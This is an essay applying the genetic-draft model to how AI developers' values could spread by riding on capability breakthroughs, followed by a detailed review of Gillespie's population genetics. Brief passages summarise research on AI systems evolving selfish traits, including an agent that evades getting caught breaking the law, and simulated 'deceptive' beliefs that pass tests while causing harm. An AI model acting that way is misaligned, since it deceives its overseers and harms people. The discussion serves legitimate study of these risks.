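# Genetic draft and whether chance or merit decides which AI values spread

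## The question and the genetics it borrows

Genetic draft is a form of random change in evolution. The population geneticist John Gillespie gave it that name around 2000. It occurs when one advantageous gene after another spreads through a population and each carries along the genes that happen to be near it. Those nearby genes become common or rare for reasons unrelated to their own effects.

A similar process could act on the values of AI systems. A model's values here are the priorities it shows when considerations conflict, such as honesty and kindness, or a user's wishes and harm to somebody else. If people choose a model mainly for what it can do, a series of technical breakthroughs would move them from developer to developer. The values behind most AI use would then depend on who had the latest breakthrough, whether or not those values were good or safe.

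In an invented case, four developers each supply a quarter of the AI use in some country. Developer A trains its models to put honesty above the user's comfort. B's models follow instructions with few questions, C's refuse at the first sign of risk, and D's weigh harm to outsiders before anything the user wants. B then finds a way to do long programming jobs at a tenth of the usual cost, and three-fifths of its rivals' use moves to B. B's share rises from 25% to 70%, while the other three fall to 10% each. Nobody moved because they liked obedient models, but most of the country's AI use now goes to them. A year later C makes a breakthrough of the same size. C rises from 10% to 64%, B drops to 28%, and A and D are left with 4% each. When each breakthrough draws three-fifths of rivals' use, the latest innovator always ends above 60%, whatever share it started with.

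### The genetic terms

A variant is one of two or more versions of a heritable trait in a population. In the AI case, a variant is one developer's set of values.

The frequency of a variant is the fraction of the population that carries it. For AI, the matching quantity is a share of use, written x. Counting use makes more sense than counting models, since a model that nobody runs has no effect. A variant reaches fixation when its frequency is 1. After that, only a new mutation or an immigrant can restore variety. For AI, that would mean a developer changing its values or a new firm arriving with different ones.

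Genetic drift is random change in a gene variant's frequency that occurs because some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others. It weakens as the population grows, much as a poll of ten thousand people is usually more accurate than a poll of a hundred. Geneticists measure diversity as the probability that two copies drawn at random differ. If each generation is a random sample of n copies from the last, diversity after t generations is on average H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ, where H₀ is the starting diversity. After a hundred generations, about 37% of the original diversity remains if n = 100, and 99% if n = 10,000. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) reproduced this formula to within half a percent with a simulated learner, each generation of which trains on samples of its parent's output.

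Linkage is the tendency of two traits to be inherited together, usually because their genes lie close together on the same chromosome. Recombination breaks linkage by swapping stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes when sexual organisms make eggs and sperm. It separates genes that lie far apart more often than genes that lie close together.

Linkage is tight when a user chooses an AI model, because a user who wants its programming skill takes the whole model, including its values. Customers can loosen the linkage somewhat through instructions and further training. The closest thing to recombination would be a rival developer copying the breakthrough into its own model, which would make the new capability available with different values. Gilestro uses "recombination" more literally, for model merging, in which engineers combine trained models by averaging their weights.

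A selective sweep is the rapid spread of a new advantageous variant through a population. For AI, it means a large shift in use towards the developer that made a breakthrough. Hitchhiking, a term John Maynard Smith and John Haigh introduced in 1974, is the spread of a trait because it travels with something advantageous. For example, suppose half the bacteria in a flask carry a harmless pigment, and all of them reproduce by plain copying. One cell acquires resistance to an antibiotic, and its descendants take over the flask. The pigment soon spreads to all the bacteria if that cell had it, and vanishes otherwise. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so the pigment's expected frequency is still one half, although its actual frequency is now either zero or one.

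Draft is the cumulative effect of many such sweeps on the pigment. A larger flask does not weaken draft the way it weakens drift, because each sweep fills the whole flask with copies of a single lucky cell, however many cells the flask holds.

### Five premises

The argument that draft governs the spread of AI values needs five premises.

1. Breakthroughs recur. Developers keep making advances large enough to change what people use, so no early winner settles the matter.
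2. Each breakthrough shifts much use to its maker. The innovator takes a substantial fraction of its rivals' use before they catch up.
3. Values travel with the model. Users who switch receive the innovator's values, and the innovator's next model keeps most of them.
4. Users select weakly on values. Few people change models over values, or they do so too slowly to undo one breakthrough before the next arrives.
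5. Merit does not affect who innovates. A developer with better values is neither more nor less likely to make the next breakthrough.

Each is an empirical claim and could be false. If breakthroughs recur, shift use from one model to another and carry values with them, then values hitchhike, but the outcome might still favour good values. Users might drift back to models they trust between breakthroughs. Or better values and better engineering might go together, perhaps because talented researchers prefer to work for careful firms. But caution could instead slow a developer down, and then the sweeps would favour worse values more often than chance would.

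The argument also fails if progress is smooth. If four developers improve at the same pace, their users have no reason to switch, so AI could advance very fast without any sweeps.

### Merit and three senses of "arbitrary"

Merit here means how good and how safe a set of values is, judged separately from its popularity and from the capability of the model that carries it. If popularity counted toward merit, the best values would win by definition. People disagree about which values are good, but the draft argument doesn't need to settle that dispute. If every developer has the same odds of innovating whatever its values, those odds don't depend on how the values are ranked.

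Calling the result arbitrary can mean that merit does not change the odds. If each developer in the invented case has a one-in-four chance of the first breakthrough, D's expected share afterwards is ¼ × 70% + ¾ × 10% = 25%, the same as before. The expected share of the developer with the worst values is also unchanged. The five premises together amount to the strong claim that merit makes no difference to the odds.

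"Arbitrary" can also mean only that nobody can predict a single outcome. Suppose D has the best values and this raises its chance of the breakthrough to 40% and its expected share to 34%. Merit now affects the odds, but D still ends up with only 10% of the market six times out of ten. Almost any noisy competition is arbitrary in this weaker sense, so one surprising winner is poor evidence that merit is irrelevant. A predictable winner doesn't show that merit matters either. If B owned nearly all the computing power, everyone could predict that it would win, even though its values played no part.

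In the remaining, causal sense, merit plays no part in bringing about the result. This can be true even when merit and success go together. A rich developer might buy more chips, which help it gain users, and also hire more safety researchers, who improve its AI's values. Good values would then spread more often than bad ones, but only because wealth produced both the good values and the success. An observer could use merit to forecast the winner, yet competition would not reward good conduct, because a poor developer that improved its AI's values would gain no users by doing so.

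Computer scientists who work with evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed candidate solutions to a problem, face the causal question in practice. When an important improvement spreads through such a population, every earlier change in its ancestry spreads too, and the program may credit those changes with a success they did not produce. *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) proposes the blunt remedy of removing all credit from a change that is connected to the current population through only one later event. By the same reasoning, a set of values that owes its whole market share to one breakthrough deserves no credit for being widespread.

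Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments have a related worry about human values. They contend that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. Dale and Saad apply these arguments to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Draft would be an odder case because, unlike a value that selection favoured, a hitchhiking value need not have benefited its carriers.

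### How evolution entered the debate about AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that evolution will shape AI whatever its designers intend. Hendrycks starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks holds that AI systems will meet all three. They will differ in goals and planning ability. Developers build new models from old ones, and reuse data and designs even when they train from scratch. Some models will be used and imitated more than others. Hendrycks argues that selection will then favour "selfish" traits, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of people, with or without any intent. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one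 told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and firms will copy it.

This worry differs from the one about draft, and the two partly conflict. Hendrycks expects values to affect success strongly enough to dominate the outcome. If he is right, users and firms do select on conduct, the fourth premise fails, and the values that prevail will be predictably bad. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* on how much natural selection can explain about advanced AI.

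Hendrycks comes closer to draft in a short fictional story. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence, sells it cheaply and dominates the field, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. The story ends well because the researchers, "luckily", had thought hard about human wellbeing. Nothing in the story suggests that this concern helped them find the algorithm, so their values spread by hitchhiking on its success, though Hendrycks doesn't use that term. Hendrycks considers the scenario highly improbable. Under draft, something like it would happen many times, with a different laboratory leading each time, and some of those laboratories would be less trustworthy than others.

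A technical appendix also uses a stricter statement of Lewontin's conditions from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It requires that a trait correlate with success partly because the trait helps cause that success. A hitchhiking value fails this test because selection acts on the capability that the value accompanies, not on the value itself.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues shifted attention from individual AI systems to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these societal systems now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces that labour. They add that AI systems may also pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people did, and that trouble in one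 societal system spreads to the others, since people can use money to win policies that make them more money. In their view, humanity would end up unable to steer events or, at worst, to secure its own survival.

Kulveit and colleagues describe beliefs and values as cultural variants that compete to spread. They point out that, historically, a culture that badly harmed its people tended to disappear when those people lost out to other groups. This rough safeguard is a crude form of selection on merit. They fear that it will weaken once AI systems can create and pass on culture without human hosts, because selection may then favour whatever AI systems transmit easily. Under genetic draft, values could change by chance without any such shift in what selection favours, even if human users made every choice, as long as they chose on capability.

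The two accounts also need different kinds of progress. Kulveit and colleagues stress that their scenario requires no sudden jumps in capability, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share. Draft, by contrast, depends on one developer making sudden jumps before the others.

### The nearest work to an application of draft

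As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying genetic draft itself to the values of AI systems. Extending Gillespie's work on genes to developers' values is therefore an inference, and the five premises are its assumptions. Several recent works use related parts of population genetics.

The closest work is a simulation by Eicher (2026), *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, which gives each model a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which is its effect on the world, and an alignment signal, which is how well it scores on a test. Models that score well contribute more to the next generation, and true value matters only to the extent that it correlates with the score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well and does harm. When true value and score were uncorrelated, deceptive beliefs should by geometry have made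 up 25% of the initial pool, and they ended at about 35%. When the correlation was perfect, they disappeared. In a version that drew beliefs from three clusters, a deceptive cluster that supplied a tenth of the beliefs at the start grew to about 32% of the final population.

Eicher also invokes linkage, and suggests that poorly scoring beliefs can spread along with well-scoring ones when a test probes similar beliefs together and beliefs mutate between generations. The evidence is indirect. Under strong selection, adding the similarity effect to mutation raised the average final score from 0.962 to 0.992, with a standard deviation of 0.025 in each case, but a higher score does not identify which beliefs spread this way. The simulation has no competing developers and no rare breakthroughs that arise independently of the test, so it cannot show how frequent or how large sweeps would have to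 be for chance to outweigh merit.

Gilestro's framework covers drift, recombination and selection in populations of AI models, but its randomness comes from sampling training data. This randomness shrinks as samples grow, so it cannot represent genetic draft.

The forum post *Value dynamics* measures selection on values directly. Its author trained two small open models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code, then had a judge choose which of each model's own answers to use for its next round of training. Measurements from the first round predicted the final strength of the trait with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The two most important measurements were how much the candidate answers varied in the trait and how closely the judge's preferences tracked it. Chance also affected the results. In one set of runs that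 differed only in their random seed, the trait grew stronger in some and weaker in others. The experiment covers only two model families and short training loops, so it is weak evidence about commercial AI. It does show that values can change quickly and fairly predictably when the selector responds to them, whereas the draft argument assumes that most users hardly respond to them.

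## Gillespie's model of genetic draft, step by step

Gillespie's model follows a neutral variant, one that doesn't affect how well its carriers reproduce. The matching assumption for AI is that users don't choose a model for its values. A full account of hitchhiking would track both the site of the advantageous mutation and the site of the neutral variant on the chromosome. Gillespie (2000), in *Genetic drift in an infinite population. The pseudohitchhiking model*, tracked only the neutral site, where each sweep appears as a sudden jump in the variant's frequency.

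### The jump

Sweeps occur at random times, on average ρ per generation, and each ends before the next begins. A sweep starts when an advantageous mutation arises on a single copy of the chromosome. Every copy is equally likely to receive it, so the probability that the mutated copy carries the neutral variant equals the variant's frequency, x. The descendants of that copy then grow to a fraction y of the population, and the share of every other lineage is multiplied by 1 − y.

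If the lucky copy carries the variant, the variant's frequency rises from x to x + y(1 − x). Otherwise it falls to x(1 − y).

Suppose x = 0.2 and y = 0.6. The variant's frequency has a 20% chance of rising to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 and an 80% chance of falling to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability-weighted average is 0.136 + 0.064 = 0.2, the same as the starting frequency.

The average stays the same for any x and y. The variant gains y(1 − x) with probability x and loses yx with probability 1 − x, so its expected change is

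x · y(1 − x) − (1 − x) · yx = 0.

The variance, which is the average squared change, is

x · y²(1 − x)² + (1 − x) · y²x² = y²x(1 − x).

In the example this comes to 0.0576, so a typical change is its square root, 0.24. That is larger than the variant's starting frequency.

Diversity is proportional to x(1 − x), and each sweep multiplies it on average by 1 − y². If two copies are drawn at random after a sweep, there is a probability of y² that both descend from the lucky copy and are therefore identical. Otherwise, they descend from two different copies and differ as often as two random copies did before the sweep. With y = 0.6, a sweep removes 36% of the diversity on average, and after five sweeps about 11% remains. A single sweep can still increase diversity. If the variant jumps from 0.2 to 0.68, x(1 − x) rises from 0.16 to about 0.22, because a split of 68 to 32 is more even than one of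 20 to 80.

Since the loss depends on the square of y, one large sweep removes much more diversity than several small ones. A sweep with y = 0.06 removes 0.36% of the diversity. A hundred such sweeps remove about 30%, still less than the 36% removed by a single sweep with y = 0.6.

### Whether the odds match the share

The expected change is zero because the copy that receives the mutation is drawn at random from the population, so a variant with 70% of the copies has a 70% chance of receiving the next mutation. An AI developer's chance of making the next breakthrough may not match its share in this way. If a developer with share x has probability p of making the next breakthrough, its expected change in share is y(p − x), which is zero only when p = x.

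The invented market gave its four developers equal odds, so p was one quarter for each. After B's breakthrough had raised its share to 70%, B's expected share after the next breakthrough was 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 25% = 43%. Under Gillespie's rule, it would have stayed at 70%.

In the long run, repeated sweeps under Gillespie's rule push one variant ever closer to fixation, and each variant's chance of being that one equals its starting frequency. With equal odds, the lead keeps passing from one developer to another, and each averages a quarter of the market over time. Merit plays no part under either rule, but a lucky set of values could become permanent only under Gillespie's rule. That rule comes closer to the AI industry if a large share of use helps a developer make the next breakthrough, for example by paying for research.

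### Adding drift

Real populations also experience drift. Geneticists often express the total randomness as an effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of a population that would lose diversity at the same rate through drift alone.

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so N individuals hold 2N copies, and drift removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the diversity per generation. Sweeps arrive at rate ρ and remove y² each, so draft removes ρE(y²) per generation, where E(y²) is the average of y² over sweeps of different sizes. Adding the two losses gives

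1/(2Nₑ) = 1/(2N) + ρE(y²),

and therefore

Nₑ = N / (1 + 2NρE(y²)).

Suppose ρE(y²) = 0.0001. One complete sweep every 10,000 generations would give this value, and so would one sweep with y = 0.6 every 3,600 generations.

| Population size N | Share of the loss due to draft | Effective size Nₑ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | about 830 |
| 10,000 | 67% | about 3,330 |
| 1 million | 99.5% | about 4,975 |
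| 1 billion | over 99.99% | about 5,000 |

Drift and draft are equally strong at N = 5,000. Drift is stronger in smaller populations and hardly matters in much larger ones. A population of a billion loses diversity almost as fast as a population of a million, because draft causes nearly all of the loss in both.

Coop and Ralph (2011), in *Patterns of neutral diversity under general models of selective sweeps*, derived a formula of the same form by tracing two copies back through their ancestors to find how soon the two lines meet. The lines meet through drift with probability 1/(2N) per generation. They also meet whenever both go back to the lucky copy of the same sweep. When new mutations balance the losses, diversity equals its value under drift alone divided by 1 + 2NρE(y²), the same divisor as in the formula for Nₑ.

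Even in an infinite population, where genetic drift disappears, some randomness remains. Gillespie (2000) named this randomness "genetic draft" in *The neutral theory in an infinite population*. It offered a possible solution to Lewontin's paradox, the puzzle that genetic diversity varies far less between species than population size does.

For AI, the counterpart of N is roughly the number of customers who choose independently. If hundreds of millions of people each pick a model for their own reasons, their whims nearly cancel out, and drift in the values of the AIs people use should be weak. Drift would be stronger if a few large firms chose for everyone else.

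### Why Nₑ is an incomplete description

Two populations can have the same Nₑ and very different histories. Consider a variant at 20% in a population with an Nₑ of 5,000. If drift is the only cause of change, the variant's frequency typically moves by about 0.4 percentage points per generation. If draft is the only cause, with one sweep of y = 0.6 every 3,600 generations on average, the frequency stays constant until a sweep raises it by 48 percentage points or lowers it by 12. The variance of the change in frequency per generation is 0.000016 in both cases.

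Gillespie therefore considered diffusion theory, the usual mathematics of drift, unsuitable for the neutral variant. It treats change as a stream of tiny steps, so he used methods designed for sudden jumps. In *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, Neher (2013) objected to describing draft through Nₑ at all, because this suggests that draft is just drift in a smaller population. Neher pointed out that a variant can stay associated with a good or bad set of neighbouring genes for many generations, which amplifies the effect of the initial luck.

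*Genetic Draft and Quasi-Neutrality in Large Facultatively Sexual Populations* (Neher and Shraiman, 2011) models organisms that reproduce sexually only some of the time. Extreme changes are so common in this model that a model of drift cannot reproduce its behavior with any value of Nₑ. By contrast, Coop and Ralph found that when sweeps are frequent but each reaches only a low frequency, their model becomes identical, in the limit, to the standard model of drift.

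How much Nₑ leaves out therefore depends on the size of the sweeps. If each AI breakthrough shifted a few percent of use, the resulting changes in values would look like drift, and an average rate would describe them well. If each shifted more than half, an average would be little help in predicting the next ten years, because the outcome would depend almost entirely on the last one or two breakthroughs.

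### How linkage sets the size of a sweep

The size of the jump depends on how long the neutral variant stays linked to the advantageous mutation. While the mutation is rare, recombination between the two nearly always moves the variant onto a chromosome without the mutation, which ends the hitchhiking. Once the mutation is common, recombination usually swaps DNA between two chromosomes that both have it, so the variant stays linked to a copy of the mutation.

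Coop and Ralph capture this with an approximation that, in the notation used here, reads

y ≈ z · e⁻ʳᵗ.

Here z is the frequency that the mutation reaches, r is the probability per generation that recombination separates the two sites, and t is the time the mutation takes to become common. That time is about ln(2N)/s, where s is the mutation's advantage.

For example, a mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of a million takes about 1,450 generations to become common. If it then reaches fixation, z = 1. For a neighbour with r = 0.0001, y is about 0.87. At r = 0.001, y is about 0.23, and at r = 0.01 it is practically zero.

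Gillespie's rule of thumb is that a sweep affects a neighbour if r/s is at most about 0.1. In the example, that limit is r = 0.001, where a sweep removes 5% to 6% of the neighbour's diversity. The University of Utah's *What is "Genetic Draft"?* (2024), a set of lecture slides, applies the rule to a mutation with an advantage of 0.1% and finds that, at a typical recombination rate, it affects neighbours within about 10,000 DNA letters on either side. The DNA in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, doesn't recombine, so a complete sweep there takes every neighbour to a frequency of 0 or 1, and E(y²) = 1.

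AI models resemble mitochondria in this respect. With r close to zero, y equals z, the fraction of rivals' use that moves to the innovator. Copying by rivals is the counterpart of recombination, so its timing should matter, as it does in the genetic model. A rival that copies the breakthrough before the innovator has gained many users can prevent most of the jump, but one that copies it after users have moved has to win them back.

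The analogy is weaker for what happens after a sweep. Coop and Ralph simulated mutations that rose quickly and then either stayed at the same frequency, reached fixation or disappeared. Neighbours some distance away lost nearly the same amount of diversity in all three cases, because recombination had separated them from the mutation before its later fate could affect them. AI values stay tied to their developer, so if the developer loses its users after a breakthrough, its values lose them too.

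### If larger populations have more sweeps

The table above uses the same ρ for every population size. This makes sense if sweeps occur mainly because the environment changes, for example when a new disease arrives, and if it changes equally often for large and small populations.

But a larger population also produces more mutations. The University of Utah slides give the sweep rate in this case as ρ = 2Nvs, where v is the rate of advantageous mutations per copy. The population has 2N copies that could mutate, and only a fraction s, approximately, of the new advantageous mutations survive the early generations, when chance can easily eliminate them.

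If ρ grows in proportion to N, then Nₑ first rises and then falls. Suppose ρE(y²) is again 0.0001 at N = 1,000, so that Nₑ starts at about 830. It peaks at about 1,120 when N is near 2,200, then drops to about 480 at N = 10,000 and 5 at a million. At a billion, the formula gives an absurd effective size of less than one individual.

The absurd result comes from assuming that sweeps don't overlap. When N is one million, this example has at least one sweep every ten generations. If each takes 1,450 generations, as in the calculation for a 1% advantage, at least 145 are under way at any moment. The mutations would start competing with one another long before that many sweeps overlapped.

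*Genetic draft*, Khan's summary of Gillespie's textbook chapter, reports that Gillespie himself called the assumption that ρ is proportional to N controversial. In his research papers, he expected ρ to rise quickly at first and then level off as N grows. That would make draft almost equally strong in all large populations.

### Mildly helpful and mildly harmful variants

In 2001 Gillespie looked at variants that have small effects of their own. Here, "advantageous" and "deleterious" (harmful) describe only a variant's effect on reproduction. The AI counterpart of an advantageous variant is a value that attracts users, whether or not the value is good.

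Under drift, selection works better in larger populations because there is less random change to hide small differences in fitness. As the population grows, weakly advantageous mutations therefore replace older variants more often, and harmful ones do so less often.

Gillespie found the reverse under draft. As the population grew, weakly advantageous replacements slowed down and deleterious ones sped up. A rising sweep rate would have this effect because it leaves selection less time to raise a slightly better variant or remove a slightly worse one. If a harmful variant is at 8% when the next sweep begins, it still has an 8% chance of being on the copy that the sweep spreads.

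These changes were small, and the replacement rates depended only weakly on population size. Gillespie tried four models of the genes that cause the sweeps, and in three of them population size had very little influence. He concluded that population size might not matter to a species' evolution. If the same held for AI, having more users would not by itself give their preferences about values more influence over which values spread.

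Gillespie made stronger claims about draft over time, as the philosopher Robert Skipper pointed out to him in an online exchange (Skipper and Gillespie 2004, in *Molecular Evolution Activities*). In the first paper of 2000, Gillespie thought draft was quite possibly more important than drift where recombination is rare, and he wanted better models and measurements before anyone extended the claim to the rest of the genome. By 2001 he was calling draft the main random force on common variants.

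Gillespie excluded very rare variants. If a variant has only j copies, the variance in the number of copies in the next generation is about j, however large the population is, so its fate depends on how many offspring those few carriers happen to have. This is also why most advantageous mutations disappear before they can start a sweep. Gillespie told Skipper that the pseudohitchhiking model was "an imperfect model" of draft, the real process.

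### When sweeps overlap

Kosheleva and Desai (2013), in *The Dynamics of Genetic Draft in Rapidly Adapting Populations*, extended draft to large populations in which many advantageous mutations spread at once. They considered organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, and gave every advantageous mutation the same benefit. Individuals differ in how many of these mutations they have accumulated.

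The leading group carries roughly 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U) more advantageous mutations than the average individual, where U is the rate of advantageous mutations per individual. For a billion individuals, a benefit of 1% and one advantageous mutation per 100,000 births, the lead is between four and five mutations. A new mutation in an average individual adds only one, so that individual's descendants remain behind the leaders and eventually die out. Nearly all the mutations that succeed arise in or near the leading group.

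A few lucky members of the leading group acquire the next advantageous mutation and found a new leading group, whose descendants later make up most of the population. Any neutral or harmful variants the founders carried become common too. So a variant's frequency still changes in random jumps, but each jump now happens among the few leaders and reaches the rest of the population later.

Kosheleva and Desai found that even a helpful mutation's own effect helps it only at the beginning, by lifting it into the leading group. Once everyone has the mutation or something equally good, its future depends on whether its carriers acquire further mutations. It then behaves like a neutral variant that is equally common in the leading group.

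Overlap also limits how fast the rate of sweeps can rise as a population grows. When mutations are rare relative to their benefit, as in one case Neher describes, the rate of adaptation rises with ln(Ns). With a benefit of 1%, a population of ten billion adapts only about 1.6 times as fast as one of ten million. Competition between mutations is thus one reason to expect ρ to level off, as Gillespie did.

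AI developers also make overlapping advances. If the genetic result carried over, a single breakthrough by a developer far behind would change little, because its model would still be worse than the leader's. The values that spread would be those of a developer already near the front when the next advance came. The winner would still be random with respect to values, but it would be one of only two or three firms.

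### Where the chance lies

In draft, an advantageous mutation arises at a random time and on a random copy of the chromosome. Once it is common enough to be safe from accidental loss, its frequency rises along a nearly deterministic curve, and the variants near it on that chromosome become more common too. In drift, by contrast, frequencies change at random in every generation.

Skipper (2004), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics*, used draft as a case study of chance in evolution. In the online exchange, he suspected that what biologists call drift might really be draft. Gillespie disagreed, replying that individuals with identical genes do leave different numbers of offspring, if only because some get hit by a car. Skipper came to agree that drift is real, and thought it better to ask when and where each process operates.

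In *Discussion of “Four Case Studies on Chance in Evolution”*, a commentary on Skipper's paper and three others, Millstein (2006) reports Skipper's view that drift and draft are different processes whose outcomes have identical mathematical models. Calling the models identical is too strong as a general claim. The expected change is zero in both, and the variances match if Nₑ is the same, but drift's small steps and draft's large jumps leave different patterns. Skipper is right that an observer cannot tell from the average loss of diversity which process caused it.

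Drift and draft are different processes. Philosophers of biology call drift "indiscriminate sampling" because physical differences between individuals have no influence on which of them reproduce more. Draft starts in the same way, since the neutral variant has no influence on where the mutation arises. But selection then favours carriers of the mutation because of what the mutation does. Jeler's *Two kinds of drift?* describes a dispute over whether drift and selection are separate processes or two aspects of a single one. Draft fits awkwardly into this dispute because selection causes most of the change, yet the result for the neutral variant is still random.

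So draft is a distinct process, though it may not involve a new kind of chance. Millstein lists six meanings of "chance" that could matter in evolution and rules out one of them, the idea that chance events have no cause. Draft would work the same way even if earlier events fully determined the mutation. Coincidence, another meaning on the list, fits draft well. It occurs when independent chains of causes happen to meet. In draft, one chain produces the mutation, another has put a particular neutral variant next to it, and neither influences the other.

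Likewise, an AI breakthrough might follow from ten years of careful planning, but chance still decides which values spread with it if the developer's values had nothing to do with its success. If those values did help, the draw is biased toward them.

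## Judge how well the theory holds in living populations

Gillespie proposed draft partly to explain why genetic diversity varies so little among species. For animals in general, draft explains much less of this pattern than he expected. It has done better in organisms whose genomes rarely or never recombine.

### Lewontin's paradox

Geneticists often measure diversity as π, the fraction of DNA positions at which two randomly chosen copies of the genome differ. If variants have no effect on reproduction, mutation adds them and drift removes them. Once the two balance, a population of N animals has

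π ≈ 4Nμ,

where μ is the mutation rate per position per generation. In animals, μ lies between about one in a billion and one in a hundred million. That is only a tenfold range, so population size should account for most of the variation in diversity. At the lower mutation rate, a species with a million members should have a π of 0.4%. A species with a billion members should have a π of about 63%, after a correction for positions that mutate more than once.

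Lewontin pointed out in 1974 that species differ far less than this. Protein surveys of his time showed about a tenfold range in diversity. DNA sequencing has since widened the range to between roughly 0.01% and 10%, but population sizes vary much more. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, compared 172 kinds of animals whose estimated populations differ by up to a factor of a trillion. On average, a population ten times larger had only 13% more diversity, which compounds to roughly a fourfold difference in diversity over the whole range.

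The population estimates are crude. Buffalo predicted each species' density from its body size and multiplied that by the area where people have recorded the species. For the Eurasian lynx, this gives about a hundred times the likely population of 50,000. Even a hundredfold error is small compared with a factor of a trillion.

Gillespie suspected that the weak relationship between population size and diversity mainly reflected a difference between arthropods and chordates (vertebrates and their nearest relatives). Buffalo found some support for this, since shared ancestry may account for about two-thirds of the variation around the trend, but the trend also appears within the arthropods alone.

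Draft seemed to solve the paradox because, in Gillespie's model, diversity hardly rises with population size once a population is large. Maynard Smith and Haigh had already suggested hitchhiking as a solution, and Gillespie credited Maynard Smith for this in his exchange with Skipper.

But the narrow range of diversity can't confirm draft by itself, because other processes could also keep diversity low. Many species may have gone through a population crash during the last ice age, and large populations take longer to regain their diversity. In many marine animals, a few parents produce most of the surviving young, which can reduce the effective population size to between a hundredth and a millionth of the actual number. Abundant species may also have lower mutation rates.

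### How Gillespie's claim grew

Gillespie made his firmest claim about DNA with little recombination in his first paper on draft, published in *Genetics* in 2000. In a second paper that year, in *Gene*, he wrote that draft "seems to be a vastly more powerful force than is genetic drift". His main reasons were that very large populations had much less diversity than drift would allow, and that a mutation with a 1% advantage should, in most species, affect a stretch of the surrounding chromosome that contains many genes. In *Evolution* in 2001, he called his conclusion "a radical new view" of random change in nature.

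In December 2004, Skipper compared passages from the three papers on a discussion board hosted by Caltech. He suggested that Gillespie had grown more confident because his models had improved and he had considered more observations, particularly from fruit flies. But much of this support was indirect. The low diversity of large populations was the pattern that draft was meant to explain, and the other explanations also predicted it.

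Earlier in the exchange, Gillespie had been more careful about where draft applies. As Skipper and Gillespie discussed in June 2004, the usual mathematics of drift may work approximately if recombination separates most variants faster than selection spreads them, and if Ns, the population size times the selective advantage, is about ten or less. It fails when linkage is tight and Ns is large. In October, Gillespie added that "in small populations, drift can overwhelm draft", as his formula implies. To explain the paradox, draft must therefore dominate in species with moderate populations as well as in the most abundant ones.

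### A comparison of forty species

To test this, biologists need to know how much diversity selection removes from neighbouring DNA in each species. They can estimate it by comparing regions of the species' genome. Where recombination is rare, a sweep carries a longer stretch of DNA along with it, so diversity should be lower than where recombination is common.

In *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species* (2015), Corbett-Detig, Hartl and Sackton applied this reasoning to 40 sexually reproducing species: 15 plants, nine mammals, six insects, five fishes, three birds and two roundworms. They divided each genome into windows of 500,000 DNA letters and compared each window's diversity with its recombination rate. They then fitted a model to estimate how diverse each species would be if selection did not affect neighbouring DNA. Since nobody knows the population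 sizes of most of these species, they treated a small body and a wide geographic range as signs of a large population.

The correlation between recombination and diversity was about 0.25 in invertebrates and 0.12 in vertebrates, which tend to have smaller populations. Selection also removed a larger fraction of neighbouring diversity in species with small bodies and wide ranges, which are signs of a large population. Size, range and the distinction between plants and animals together explained 64% of the variation in that fraction. Other differences between the species, such as genome size and the quality of the genetic maps, explained only 34% by themselves, and adding the signs of population size raised the figure to 64%. Corbett-Detig and colleagues concluded that selection may explain Lewontin's paradox.

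The trend is in the direction Gillespie predicted, but draft need not be the cause. Selection against harmful mutations, called background selection, can also reduce diversity because nearby neutral variants are lost along with the mutations. Corbett-Detig and colleagues estimated the combined effect of sweeps and background selection. In the standard models of background selection, a population ten times larger still has ten times as much diversity if nothing else changes, so background selection can't solve the paradox the way repeated sweeps could.

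DNA that does not recombine might give a clearer answer. Corbett-Detig and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazin and colleagues, who found no correlation between diversity in mitochondrial DNA and diversity in the rest of the genome. This is consistent with draft in mitochondria, but mitochondria also copy themselves and pass between generations in unusual ways, so the cause is hard to identify.

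### How far sweeps fall short

According to Buffalo, Coop reanalysed the forty-species data in 2016 and concluded that selection removes far too little diversity to explain the paradox, even if it removes more from larger populations. Adding back the diversity that sweeps and background selection had removed gave values that were still closely related to the observed ones. If these processes explained the paradox, the corrected values should have shown the huge differences between rare and abundant species that drift predicts.

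In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, selection has one of the strongest known effects on neighbouring DNA. A detailed estimate is that this effect removes 77% of the fly's genetic diversity. Restoring the lost diversity would increase the total only about fourfold, whereas the paradox involves gaps of several orders of magnitude.

Buffalo calculated how much diversity each species should have if selection were as strong in all of them as it is in this fly. The calculation started from the diversity that drift alone would allow at each species' estimated population size. The formula resembles Gillespie's, with an extra term for background selection. Buffalo used about one successful advantageous mutation every 430 generations across the whole genome, and 1.6 new harmful mutations per fly per generation.

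With these numbers, ρE(y²), the fraction of diversity that sweeps remove per generation in Gillespie's model, is between one in a hundred million and one in ten million. Drift and draft are then equally strong in a population of 5 million to 50 million. In the earlier worked example, that population was 5,000 because the assumed ρE(y²) was at least a thousand times higher.

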